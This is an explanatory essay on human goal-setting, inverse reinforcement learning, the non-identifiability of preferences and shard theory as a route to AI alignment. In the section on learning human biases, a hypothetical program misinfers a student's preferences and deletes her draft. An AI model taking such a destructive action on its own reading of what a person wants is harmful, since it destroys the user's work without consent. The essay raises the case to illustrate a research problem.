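Planning depth here is an estimate that depends on the model, because nobody can directly count the moves a player considers. The eye movements make the estimate more credible, because with a model that predicted only moves, researchers might have confused deeper search with better judgement of positions.

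People can also shorten a plan by leaving things out of their picture of the world. Mark Ho and colleagues (2022), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, asked people to move through mazes on a screen and then to say how aware they had been of each obstacle. Their model assumes that people represent the set of obstacles with the highest value of

expected utility of the resulting plan − cost of the obstacles represented

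For example, suppose one wall blocks the direct route and ignoring it would add eight steps, while another wall stands in a corner that no sensible route goes near. If representing each wall takes as much effort as one step, a planner should represent the first and ignore the second. People did report being more aware of the obstacles that were worth representing according to the model.

This differs substantially from AIXI, which takes account of every computable environment at every step. But as with resource rationality in general, it remains unclear how people find the best simplification, because a person would have to consider the wall in the corner before she could be certain that she can ignore it. Ordinary perception may solve much of this problem with little computation, for instance if people look along the direct route and notice only what is in the way.

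### Games that people invent

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the participants' goals. People also set goals for themselves, and some are peculiar. *Goals as reward-producing programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2025) mentions Gareth Wild, who decided to park in every space of a supermarket car park.

To study such goals, Davidson and colleagues put people in a simulated child's bedroom full of toys and asked them to invent a single-player game with a scoring system. Participants described their games in ordinary English, could try them out, and could then change the rules. The researchers collected 98 usable games and translated each one by hand into a program in a language designed for the purpose. The program takes a record of what a player did and returns a score. A game of throwing balls into a bin, for example, might become:

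- Setup: the bin stays on the bed throughout.
- Condition: the player holds a ball, then the ball moves without the player holding it, then it comes to rest in the bin.
- Score: one point for each time this happens.

Many games contained the same building blocks. Davidson and colleagues counted every combination of a time word, such as "once", and a condition, such as "the player is holding an object", regardless of which object it was. They found 126 different structures. The five most common made up 47.5 percent of all uses, while half of the 126 appeared only once. The researchers see the frequent structures as evidence that people build new goals from familiar parts, and the rare ones as evidence of creativity.

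People also used common sense about objects. They usually threw balls and stacked blocks. A few threw blocks, but nobody tried to stack balls.

The researchers then built a program that invents games. It scores a game on 89 features, such as its size and whether its parts relate to each other. It learned how much weight to give each feature by comparing the 98 human games with about 100,000 copies in which part of the game's code had been replaced at random. It then repeatedly altered games and kept the highest-scoring one of each of 2,000 kinds.

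A hundred new participants rated a selection of human and computer-generated games without knowing which were which. They gave similar ratings to human games and to generated games of the same kinds. People had invented games of only 47 of the 2,000 kinds, and the raters found generated games of the other kinds less human-like, less fun to play and harder to understand. One such game gave points for stacking blocks and took points away for throwing golf balls into a bin, two activities with no obvious connection.

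The model therefore imitates people well in the parts of the space that people visited, and less well elsewhere. Even the first result doesn't prove that the games are equally good, because raters agreed poorly with one another and a small difference would have been hard to detect. The model's scores predicted which games people would find human-like and fun, but higher-scoring games seemed less creative. The model had apparently learned what a typical game looks like, which is only part of what leads someone to invent a new one.

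### How much depends on the translation

Davidson and colleagues developed their programming language while translating the games, and extended it when a game contained something they couldn't yet express. They also left out six games that were unclear and two that were too complicated. So it is unsurprising that the remaining games fit the language. The experiment is evidence that a fairly small set of operations can describe these goals, but it doesn't show that participants had anything like these programs in their heads.

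The counts depend on the language, just as the length of a rule for sorting objects does. If the language had a single word for "throw", several common structures would merge into one. If it distinguished rolling from throwing, some structures would split, and more would probably appear only once. Each participant also contributed just one game, so the repeated structures show that different people use the same parts, but not that any individual reuses her own.

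*Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*, a follow-up study by Davidson, Todd and colleagues, reduced some of these problems. It used a simple game in which a player launches a ball by choosing its power and direction. The researchers collected 394 goals that participants had invented, such as landing the ball in a basket with extra points for breaking boxes on the way. A language model first translated each goal into a program, and the researchers checked and corrected the translation. Participants also took at least six shots at their own goal and scored each one, so the researchers could compare the program's scores with the participant's. This is a much better check than the researchers' own reading of a description. But the researchers still chose the language the programs were written in, and they asked only for goals that people could measure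 objectively.

Because a shot has only 100 levels of power and 360 directions, the researchers could calculate the score of all 36,000 possible shots for every goal. After playing, people tended to rate goals as more difficult if a slight change of aim would spoil the best shots, though the correlation was modest, at 0.22. Their predictions of difficulty before playing showed no such correlation. People could thus invent a goal without knowing in much detail how hard it would be. The programs also helped to infer a player's goal from her shots.

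It may be impossible to write a scoring program for some goals. Davidson and colleagues give the example of wanting to do well in school, which has no obvious one. A student might begin by counting her marks, then decide that understanding the subject matters more. Part of her goal would be to work out what should count as success.

### Why a score on single states can fail

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards, usually treats every goal as maximising total future reward. In *Toward Complex and Structured Goals in Reinforcement Learning*, Davidson and Gureckis (2024) argue that this is inadequate both for people who specify goals to machines and for agents that set their own tasks.

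In one game, a player throws a ball against a wall and then catches it. We can't tell whether a player has done this by scoring each moment only on how the room looks at that moment. A point for having the ball in hand would reward a player who never throws it, and a point for the ball touching the wall would reward someone who lets it roll away afterwards. The catch looks the same whether the ball bounced off the wall or the player just tossed it in the air, so any score for that moment alone would be the same in both cases.

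Goals with "until" or "before" have the same problem. If someone stacks blocks until the tower falls, a score for the final state can't reward a taller tower, because the blocks end up in a heap on the floor whether she stacked three or nine.

David Abel and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that some tasks defeat every reward function of this kind. A Markov reward function gives a score that depends only on the current state and the action taken in it. Suppose a player alternates between two rooms, whatever she does, and presses a left or right button in each. Her goal is to use the same button in both rooms, and it doesn't matter which one. Let r₁ and r₂ be the scores for pressing each button in the first and second rooms. Pressing left twice must be better than pressing left and then right:

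r₁(left) + r₂(left) > r₁(left) + r₂(right)

so r₂(left) must be greater than r₂(right). But pressing right twice must also be better than pressing right and then left:

r₁(right) + r₂(right) > r₁(right) + r₂(left)

so r₂(right) must be greater than r₂(left). No pair of numbers can satisfy both requirements. Abel and colleagues also give methods for finding a suitable reward function when one exists, so the result doesn't mean that such functions usually fail.

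Michael Bowling and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what preferences must be like for rewards of this kind to represent them. Besides the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, they need a further axiom about time. In the simplest case, without discounting, take any first event t and any two continuations, X and Y. The person must be indifferent between these lotteries:

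- an even chance of "t and then X" or "Y alone"
- an even chance of "t and then Y" or "X alone"

This is reasonable if the event t adds the same amount to the total whatever follows it, but not for a "then" goal. Let t be the ball hitting the wall, X a catch and Y a miss, and suppose only a catch off the wall counts as success. The first lottery gives an even chance of success and the second gives none. A player who prefers the first violates the axiom, although her preference is sensible and satisfies the other four axioms.

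A defender of reward functions can reply that the state should include more information. If it records whether the ball has hit the wall since the player threw it, a reward function can represent the game exactly by giving a point for a catch only after a recorded hit. Recording the last button pressed likewise solves the problem of the two rooms. Davidson and colleagues' software takes this approach, turning each scoring program into a device that tracks the player's progress and awards points at the right moment.

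The reply is correct, but the modeller then has to explain what the state should record, and can't decide that without already knowing the goal. The wall matters in one game and the height of the tower in another. Recording everything would avoid the decision, but it would bring back utility over whole histories, which predicts nothing. A short scoring program is more informative because it specifies which parts of the past matter.

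### Self-set goals and AIXI's reward

AIXI doesn't face the problem of the ball and the wall, because its environment can base rewards on the whole history. The environment could give a point for every catch off the wall, and AIXI would learn to play. The larger difference from people is that AIXI's reward comes from outside, as part of what it observes. AIXI can pursue an intermediate goal to get more reward, but it can't adopt a goal for its own sake, revise it after a disappointing first attempt or give it up. The participants in Davidson and colleagues' study wrote their own scoring rules and could change them after playing.

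One could still describe people as a kind of AIXI whose rewards come from their own brains. On this view, a child who invents a ball game is maximising a more basic reward, such as fun or novelty, and the game's rules are only a means to it. Davidson and colleagues mention several such rewards as possible additions to their model, such as curiosity and learning progress (how quickly one is improving). They have not tested whether any of these explains the games people choose.

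If learning progress is the reward, people should keep playing a game while they are improving and lose interest once they have mastered it. If novelty is the reward, they should lose interest sooner, even while still improving. A researcher could measure improvement and novelty separately and see which predicts when people stop playing.

The bedroom experiment is evidence of what kinds of goals people can construct when they have a reason to. It can't establish why people set themselves goals, because the researchers asked for games and paid for them, with a bonus if a game met their requirements. As far as anyone knows, nobody paid Gareth Wild to fill in his map of the car park, but we can't tell from a single case whether he did it for the novelty or because he wanted to finish what he had started.

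## Inferring what people want from what they do

Anyone who watched Gareth Wild could see which parking spaces he had used, but would have to infer why. Computer scientists call the general problem inverse reinforcement learning. It starts with someone's actions and looks for the reward function behind them, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for good actions. Psychologists call a similar inference inverse planning, in which people ask which goals would make another person's actions sensible.

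### Working backwards from a choice

Both kinds of inference need a rule that connects what people want to what they do. If the rule were that people always take the best action, a single slip would rule out a person's true goal for ever. Most models therefore assume only that people choose better actions more often. In the most common version, the probability of an action a is

P(a) = exp(β × Q(a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(a′))

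where Q(a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking a, and the sum runs over all the available actions a′. The number β measures how reliably she picks the better action. If β is 0 she chooses at random, and if it is very large she almost always chooses the best. Researchers call someone who follows this rule noisily rational.

Suppose a café offers cake or fruit, β is 1, and an observer considers two hypotheses about a customer: cake is worth 2 to her and fruit 0, or the reverse. Under the first hypothesis she takes cake with probability e²/(e² + 1) = 0.88, and under the second with probability 0.12. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely and she takes cake, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.88 that she prefers it. If she takes cake on three days and fruit on a fourth, the probability rises to 0.98 despite the day she chose fruit.

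But her choices depend only on β multiplied by the difference in reward. If she takes cake on 88 percent of days, she might have a β of 1 and a difference of 2, or a β of 2 and a difference of 1. A negative β would describe someone who tends to choose what she likes less. If her β were −1 and her reward for fruit were 2 higher than for cake, she would also take cake on 88 percent of days, so her choices alone can't show which she prefers.

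### A planner and a reward

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) showed that this difficulty is general. They model a person as a reward function and a "planner", which turns a reward function into a policy (what the person would do in every situation). The planner includes all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. To make the observer's task as easy as possible, they suppose the observer already knows the person's full policy.

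Even then, every reward function fits. For any policy and any reward function there is a planner that turns one into the other, namely the planner that returns this policy whatever reward function it receives. A person who always takes cake, for example, might be any of these:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Cake | She picks what she wants most |
| To avoid cake | She picks what she wants least |
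| Nothing | She follows the rule "take cake" |

Armstrong and Mindermann show how to construct all three descriptions for any policy. In the first, an unrestricted reward function rewards whatever the person does, which implies that the professor who walked up to the closed doorway wanted to walk up to a closed doorway. The second reverses both the reward function and the planner, and in the third the reward is always 0.

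Inverse reinforcement learning has other ambiguities, but they are less serious. Doubling every reward doesn't change which action is best, so it matters little if an observer can't rule it out. Two reward functions may also lead a perfect planner to behave identically in one environment, but watching the planner in enough other environments would distinguish them. More environments can't distinguish the three descriptions of the cake eater, because the observer already knows what she would do in all of them.

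Because of this ambiguity, a program that tries to help her could do badly. Suppose that giving her the food she wants is worth 1 point and giving her the other is worth −1. A program that always serves cake falls 2 points short of the best result if she dislikes cake. A program that tosses a coin falls 1 point short on average, whichever she prefers. No program can guarantee a shortfall of less than 1 point, half the worst possible. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show more generally that, for any policy a program follows, some reward function makes its shortfall at least half the worst possible.

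### Why the simplest explanation isn't the right one

A preference for simple hypotheses, such as the one built into Solomonoff induction, usually overcomes results of this kind. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that it doesn't help here. They measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest program that describes both.

The argument starts with any pair of planner and reward function that fits the person's behaviour. A short program can apply the planner to the reward function to recover the policy. Another short program can turn that policy into a planner that ignores its input, and pair it with a reward of 0. The "wants nothing" description is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest pair. If the shortest pair takes 1,000 bits and these two steps take 30, the description takes at most 1,030. Similar steps produce the other two descriptions.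 Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function of any sensible pair also gives a pair that fits the same behaviour and is only a few bits longer, so simplicity can't be used to tell whether a person wants something or its opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the intended pair is not among the shortest, mainly because it has to separate bias from preference in far more detail than people realise. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The intended pair must specify how much of each price came from the digits and how much from a liking for chocolate. The person's behaviour doesn't determine that split, and people's judgements about what is rational vary between cultures and individuals. If the intended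 pair took 1,100 bits, a prior that halves the weight for each extra bit would give it at most 2^(−70) times the weight of the "wants nothing" description.

Armstrong and Mindermann concede that in some programming languages the intended pair would have the shortest code, but choosing such a language for that purpose requires already knowing the intended pair. Their result covers languages that can briefly express steps such as "apply the planner to the reward function". Considering running time doesn't help either, because following a fixed rule takes no longer than the behaviour itself. Another suggestion is to require that the planner and the reward function be about equally complex. This would exclude the three descriptions in the table but admit mixtures of them, such as one in which the person follows a fixed rule in half of all situations and wants exactly what she does in the other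 half.

The choice between these descriptions does not matter for predicting behaviour. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the two researchers, explains that if two theories always make the same predictions, no data will ever change their relative probability. But the choice does matter to someone who acts on the answer. A host who predicts what the cake eater will take should have cake ready in all three cases, but a host who wants to please her should steer her towards fruit if she dislikes cake and chooses perversely. The choice also matters for programs that must act in new surroundings or outperform the people they learn from.

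Examining how a person decides could provide evidence about her goals that her behaviour can't. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and only four tens would beat her. That hand is improbable, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the betting and decides who gets the money. She may want to win, and have judged from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. She calls in both cases, though the goals are opposite. If Alice were a computer program, we could find the line that makes her call and check whether it requires a high or a low chance of winning. But we would have to know which variable represented that chance, and the variables in a brain aren't labelled.

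### Learning a planner from data

Even if some assumption is unavoidable, a weak one might be enough. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tests whether a program can learn a person's biases from data. In one example, a graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. She probably underestimated the work. But a program that attributed her behaviour to a strong preference for immediate rewards might infer that she enjoys writing at night, and delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

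Their method assumes that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This isn't enough, because a planner that perfectly maximizes a reward function acts just like one that perfectly minimizes the opposite function. So they added one of two assumptions. In one version, they gave the program the person's reward function for some of the tasks. In the other, they gave it no reward functions, but its model of the planner began as an imitation of a perfect planner and could then adapt to the person.

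The "people" were 12 simulated planners moving around grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or a penalty. Some planners were short-sighted, some were over- or underconfident that their moves would succeed, and some gave in to nearby temptations. Half of them also chose noisily. Shah and colleagues used each inferred reward function to plan a new route, and measured how much of the greatest possible reward this route earned:

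| What the program did | Average reward earned |
|---|---|
| Assumed a perfect planner | 67.0% |
| Assumed a noisily rational planner | 79.7% |
| Learned the planner, with some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Learned the planner, starting from a perfect one | 86.4% |
| Learned the planner with neither advantage | 2.6% |

The last row comes close to demonstrating Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Shah and colleagues also tested how well each version predicted the simulated planners' moves after the walls had changed. For the planner that made no mistakes, the version with neither advantage predicted 72 percent of moves correctly, even though it had learned almost nothing about the planner's goals. The version that started from a perfect planner predicted 64 percent.

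To learn a planner, the program had to use a neural network that only approximates planning, which reduced the reward it earned. When the observed planner made no mistakes, exact calculation earned 98.1 percent of the possible reward, while the network given some of the rewards earned 86.9 percent. Shah and colleagues conclude that the approximation loses more reward than learning the biases gains, but this depends on which planner is observed. Exact calculation that assumed a perfect planner earned at least 96 percent for four of the five biased planners without noise, but less than 9 percent for some of the noisy ones. The biased planners may have been easy cases, because a planner that eventually reaches the best square and stays there reveals where that square is, however bad its route. People's goals are harder to infer this way, since few of them are places where a person stops and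 stays.

### When mistakes are informative

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that an observer can often learn more about what someone wants if the person is irrational than if she is perfectly rational, provided the observer knows how she goes wrong. A rational customer who prefers cake to fruit takes it every time, whether she likes it slightly more or very much more. A noisily rational customer with a β of 1 takes cake 60 percent of the time if she prefers it by 0.4 and 95 percent of the time if she prefers it by 3. An observer who knows β can work out how much more she likes cake from how often she chooses fruit.

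Chan and colleagues used simulated people because nobody can directly observe a real person's reward function. Asking people what they want, or inferring it from their behaviour, already requires assumptions about their biases. The simulated people departed from rationality in several ways, including noise, optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control. In small random environments, every bias except the one modelled on prospect theory had at least some strength at which it made behaviour more informative about the reward function than perfect rationality did.

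In a driving simulation by Chan and colleagues, a car has to merge into a lane of traffic, and an observer must work out which of four reward functions the driver has. Drivers who plan seven steps ahead all merge in much the same way, so the observer learns almost nothing and on average gives the true reward function a probability of about 0.25. Observing drivers who plan only three steps ahead raises the average to about 0.5, because those who like speed try to overtake by going off the road. (Both figures are geometric averages, calculated from the reported log-likelihoods.) Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot.

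The benefit disappears if the observer has the wrong model. In the simulations, an observer who treated systematically biased people as noisily rational often did worse than one who ignored their behaviour and kept the prior. Suppose a woman would enjoy a distant café more than a nearby one, but doesn't think far enough ahead to consider it. An observer starts with even odds on which café she would enjoy more, and assumes a β of 1 and a difference in reward of 2. Each visit to the nearby café then favours the wrong hypothesis by e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1. After five visits, the observer gives the correct hypothesis a probability of about 0.00005, and each further visit lowers it.

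A rough model of a person's biases may be good enough, though. In many of the simulations, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one who assumed noisy rationality. So did an observer who knew that a person was short-sighted but had the wrong formula for it. These results are encouraging for inferring what a person with one known bias wants, but real people have a mixture of biases, some of which psychologists may not have discovered. Chan and colleagues leave tests with real people to future work.

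### How people allow for mistakes

People infer others' goals from their actions every day, and they start young. At 18 months, children will help an adult who has tried and failed to do something, which suggests that they can infer a goal the adult never reached. In 2009 Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum explained such abilities as inverse planning. In their model, an observer assumes that another person plans rationally but acts with some noise, and uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each goal she might have. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, report that such models' predictions closely match people's judgements.

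Noise in single actions is a poor explanation for larger mistakes, such as locking oneself out of the house. The older model also requires the observer to work out the best plan for every possible goal in advance, which would take far too long outside simple problems. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore model a person who plans only a limited number of steps ahead, carries out that partial plan and then plans again. The observer keeps a set of hypotheses, each with a goal and a partial plan, and extends a plan only when the person reaches its end.

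They compared this model with eight people's judgements about an agent in a maze. The agent wants one of three gems, some of which are behind locked doors, and each key opens only one door. The model's probabilities had a correlation of 0.89 with people's average judgements, compared with 0.51 for a version of the older model. In another test, five people planned routes or moves towards goals, and the program had to identify each goal. After three-quarters of the actions, its first choice was right 79 percent of the time with three possible gems and 73 percent of the time in a word puzzle with five possible words. This second test is small, but it matters more for judging accuracy because real people produced the plans, mistakes included.

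In one of the animations from *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021), the agent uses a key to open the first of two doors in front of the red gem, when it should have collected two more keys first. Observers recognised that the agent wanted the red gem as soon as the first door opened, even though they knew it could no longer get there. The older model's estimate of the goal shifted towards the yellow gem instead, because that was the only gem the agent could still reach without a key.

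In a second experiment, an agent stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words. When it spelled "paer", observers inferred that it was trying to spell "pear". The older model gave a higher probability to "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer". Alanqary and colleagues' model allows for mistaken goals such as misspellings, as well as short-sighted plans and accidental actions. Its inferences had a correlation with people's average judgements of 0.87 in the gem experiment and 0.86 in the word experiment. But the older model predicted people's judgements slightly better when the only mistakes were accidental actions, and it also did well when the agent in the word puzzle made planning mistakes that it soon corrected.

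Observers seem to make these allowances without always noticing the mistakes. When asked about animations that contained a mistake, 81 percent of people in the first experiment and 70 percent in the second said there was one. They correctly identified accidental actions only 20 percent of the time. So people may distinguish between kinds of mistake when they infer a goal, as the model does, but they can't reliably report doing so.

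### What observers assume

None of this contradicts Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. They accept that people routinely judge one another's goals and often agree. They infer that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation. They call these "normative assumptions" because they concern what people are likely to want and what counts as approximately rational.

In the gem experiment, the researchers supplied some of these assumptions. Participants knew that the agent wanted one of three gems and was trying to get it. An agent that wanted to keep the red gem locked away forever could have wasted the key in the same way, and doing so would have achieved its goal. Participants couldn't give that answer, and it probably occurred to few of them. The experiment therefore provides good evidence about how people use such assumptions to infer goals, but little about where the assumptions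 come from.

Shared assumptions also explain agreement better than they explain accuracy, because observers who all make the same wrong assumption will agree and be wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, so the assumptions can't all be universal. Asking the person what she wanted requires assuming that she knows and will say, which is hardly controversial for simple tasks. Researchers can have people write down a goal before they act, as Davidson and colleagues did with their ball-launching game, and then check observers' guesses against it.

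At least some of the assumptions are easy to state formally. Orseau and colleagues, whose method classifies behaviour as an agent's or a device's, describe an agent that takes the best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. They treat every value of ε from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand. If there are always two options and one is better, their formula gives a series of T choices, of which k were the better option, the probability

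1 / [(T + 1) × C(T, k)]

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of T. Suppose a woman takes cake ten times out of ten. If she wants cake, k is 10 and the probability is 1/11. If she wants fruit, k is 0 and the probability is again 1/11, because ε might be close to 1. Now add the assumption that ε is at most 1/2, meaning that people choose the better option at least half the time. Her choices then become 2,047 times as probable if she wants cake as if she wants fruit. (The problem is smaller in the researchers' own grid, where a triangle can move in four directions. An agent that avoids the best move there has several others to choose from, so its exact path is less predictable.)

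One short assumption is therefore enough to exclude the perverse cake eater, though no amount of behaviour could have justified that assumption. Choosing between explanations that are all reasonable is much harder. Baker and colleagues suggested that people often change goals midway, and Orseau and colleagues therefore also allow an agent to switch goals at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). If someone walking towards a gem turns round at step 9, the probability that she has switched goals is 0.1 before the observer considers where she goes next. In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model, which has no switching, the same turn must mean that she planned badly and is going back for a key. If she returns with the key, that may show which explanation is right. If she never returns, the conclusion of a model that included both possibilities would depend on its assumptions about how often people change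 their minds and how often they plan badly.

Resource rationality might provide these assumptions systematically, by deriving a person's mistakes from her limited time and memory. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely difficult in practice. They also object that it would treat human goals as roughly the same as evolution's. That objection applies mainly to theories that justify our biases by how well they worked for our ancestors. It applies less to Alanqary and colleagues' model, which limits how far ahead a person looks but doesn't assume that the limit is the best one.

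These experiments also assume a very short list of possible goals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that people's goals are endlessly varied and that many are only steps towards others. Researchers could make the list unlimited by representing goals as scoring programs, like those for invented games, and treating shorter programs as more probable, but they would still have to choose the programming language. If a person's preferences change with the wording of a question, there may also be no single reward function to find.

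Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that anyone can fully define what counts as a reasonable description of a person without already having solved the problem of inferring what people want. The definition would have to specify, for instance, when a student's late nights suggest that she enjoys working late and when they suggest that she misjudged the work. Her friends may well be able to tell which it is, but Armstrong and Mindermann know of no simple and explicit theory of how people make such judgements.

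## Human values as evidence about alignment

A researcher who can't infer a person's goals from her behaviour could instead study how she came to have them. Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, who work on AI alignment, argued in 2022 that their field had neglected this approach. People are the only known generally intelligent minds that care about things in the world, such as friends, dogs and diamonds. Some process in each person's life must have produced that caring, so an explanation exists, whereas many of the problems theorists had posed about idealised agents may have no neat solution.

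### People who like diamonds

One of those problems is to write a program that, given unlimited computing power, would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond seems easy to define as carbon atoms that each bond with four others. Proposed solutions started from a version of AIXI that values diamond instead of reward, and had to ensure that it would keep valuing diamond if its theory of physics changed. If the program identified diamond by looking for atoms in its model of the world, and later adopted a theory in which atoms weren't basic, its goal might no longer refer to anything.

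Turner objects that there is too little evidence to justify starting with such a specific question. He compares it to a friend suggesting, when you have lost your phone, that you look at an exact latitude and longitude. Many people already value diamonds, and he would rather find out which rewards and experiences led them to do so.

The diamond example is weaker than the general argument, because hardly anyone values diamonds for their carbon bonds. People mostly want them as scarce and expensive symbols, partly because of advertising. People's desire for diamonds is evidence that learning can produce a lasting concern for something outside the learner, but not that a designer could choose the object of that concern in advance.

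In a 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI alignment, Pope gave a further reason to copy the process that forms human values. Suppose someone wants a replica of a painting. A photograph would match its colours more exactly than a painter could, but a painter's copy would also have brushstrokes and smell of paint, even if nobody had thought to ask for these. Similarly, if people don't fully know what their values consist of, copying how values form might reproduce aspects that no designer would have listed. This argument requires that developers be able to copy that process. Pope thinks modern AI training already resembles human learning, because both consist mainly of predicting incoming signals, with a smaller amount of learning from reward.

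Critics reply that people treat one another well partly because they have similar amounts of power, and that people treat animals much worse. Defenders answer that some people do care about animals, and that whatever makes them care is worth finding. They also point out that no bird can lift a ton, yet the principles of bird flight apply to aircraft that can. This comparison is a good reason not to dismiss a mechanism because it first appeared at a small scale, but it isn't evidence that human kindness would survive a large increase in power.

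### From a friend's smile to a friendship

Turner and Pope's account of the process is shard theory. Past rewards create shards, each of which influences decisions when particular situations activate it. The theory assumes that people are born with a fairly simple reward system, that most of the brain's detailed circuitry is learned, and that people constantly learn to predict what will happen around them.

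*The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Turner worked, uses a friendship as an example. A woman tells a joke, her friend smiles, and the reward centre in the woman's brain responds. Her brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as deciding to meet the friend and thinking of the joke. This step, called credit assignment, also strengthens similar thoughts. The next time the friend is nearby, the woman is more likely to think of spending time together and to do it.

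So far this could be a habit. But as she learns more about the world, the shard can influence her plans. Thinking about her friend's birthday may lead her to book a train ticket a month ahead. In shard theory, most such influences are eventually about things in a person's model of the world, such as the friend, rather than the reward that originally created them.

A thought experiment illustrates the difference between wanting a friend to be happy and wanting the pleasure of believing that she is. Suppose a woman can press one of two buttons. The first would make her friend miserable but convince the woman that her friend was happy. The second would make her friend happy but convince the woman that her friend was miserable. Someone who wanted only the pleasure of the belief would press the first, but many people would say they'd press the second. A woman who pressed the second would still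 be acting on an idea in her own head, but that idea would be about her friend's future, not her own later feelings.

Shards also make choices depend on the situation. Suppose that when her friend is in the room, the friendship shard adds 2 to the score for going out, and a shard for doing good work adds 1 to the score for staying in. When she is alone at her desk, the scores are 0.5 and 1.5. Under the exponential choice rule with β = 1, she goes out with probability 0.73 when her friend is there and 0.27 when she is alone. A utility function that depends on the situation could also describe her choices, but shard theory explains why they differ, because her friend was there when the earlier rewards occurred.

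*Shard theory is it true for humans* compares the theory with psychology and neuroscience and finds its emphasis on context well supported. In a 2016 experiment, people searched for circles of particular colours, some of which earned them money. The rewarded colours came to catch their attention at once, especially if they released more dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward. The field experiment on stale popcorn at the cinema also supports the emphasis on context.

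The same review finds that the theory neglects deliberate control. Someone who reaches for a carton of juice may stop because she remembers it belongs to a colleague. A shard theorist can say that a shard for being considerate outweighed the one for juice. But a theorist who is free to add a shard whenever behaviour requires one can explain any action, as she could with an unrestricted utility function. To test the theory, a researcher would have to record which rewards a person received in which situations, and predict from that record what she will later want and in which situations.

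### What twins can show

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected in 2022 that shard theory leaves too little room for genes. His evidence is heritability, the share of the differences between people in a population that goes with genetic differences between them. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. The simplest estimate is therefore

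heritability = 2 × (correlation for identical twins − correlation for fraternal twins)

If scores on a political questionnaire correlated at 0.5 between identical twins and 0.3 between fraternal twins, heritability would be 0.4. Shared upbringing would account for 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 of the variation, and everything else, including measurement error, would account for the remaining 0.5.

Miller cites a 2015 analysis of 17,804 traits, based on more than 14 million pairs of twins. The average heritability was 0.49, and shared upbringing usually had negligible effects. He puts the heritability of both political values and the main personality traits at about 0.4, and reports that moral and religious values are heritable too. These results are strong evidence that parents can't give a child whatever values they like.

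He also argues that if genes supplied only a simple reward system at birth, their influence should fade as people gained experience. Instead, it often grows. The heritability of intelligence rises from about 0.2 in infancy to about 0.8 in adulthood, and that of helpful behaviour rises between the ages of two and seven.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with AI safety in mind, thinks such findings are compatible with learned values. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, he accepts both that genes substantially predict personality and that people learn their goals from scratch. He thinks people inherit reward functions that differ from person to person, and that each person gradually settles into the ways of thinking and behaving that best suit their own. A child disposed to like authoritarian ideas can't adopt them until she hears them, but she will probably have heard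 some by adulthood, so heritability should rise with age.

This answers Miller's argument about age, although it would be more convincing if someone could measure a person's reward function separately from the values it is supposed to explain. Pope said that he and Turner had not meant to deny the influence of genes, and that he expected genes to explain about half the variation in a typical trait.

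Heritability is poor evidence about how a value develops. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* distinguishes it from innateness. For example, genes build human legs, but most differences in leg number come from accidents, so the heritability of leg number is low. The Biologist's *An age-old question* reports that the psychologist Eric Turkheimer accepts that genes influence every human trait but questions attempts to quantify that influence. In *Heritability* (2025), Byrnes says that using family history to guess someone's adult traits is a different task from judging whether an intervention could change them. A heritability of 0.4 helps with the first task, but an AI designer couldn't use it to determine whether genes specify a particular value or only the rewards from which a person learns it.

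The remaining dispute is about how precisely genes can shape what people value. Turner and Pope argue that genes can't easily make people fear death directly, because the neurons that come to represent death differ between individuals and nobody could specify them in advance. Miller replies that genes build hearts and retinas without any such foresight, because natural selection keeps the variants that work. But selection only explains why a useful fear would spread, not how a brain could produce it, which is what Turner and Pope are asking.

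### Approval and culture

Much of what people value comes from other people. As *Shard theory is it true for humans* points out, humans imitate from infancy, and most of the ideas behind their long-term plans probably come from what others have told or shown them. A school leaver may start looking at universities because everyone around her does, without having worked out that a degree would serve her goals.

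In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), Byrnes proposes a mechanism he calls Approval Reward. When two people are paying attention to each other, each person's brain produces a reward if the other seems pleased and the opposite if the other seems displeased. The response then spreads to imagined reactions, so a person feels proud of keeping a rule even when nobody is watching. Someone saving for a car enjoys her self-discipline now because she can tell her friends about it or imagine doing so.

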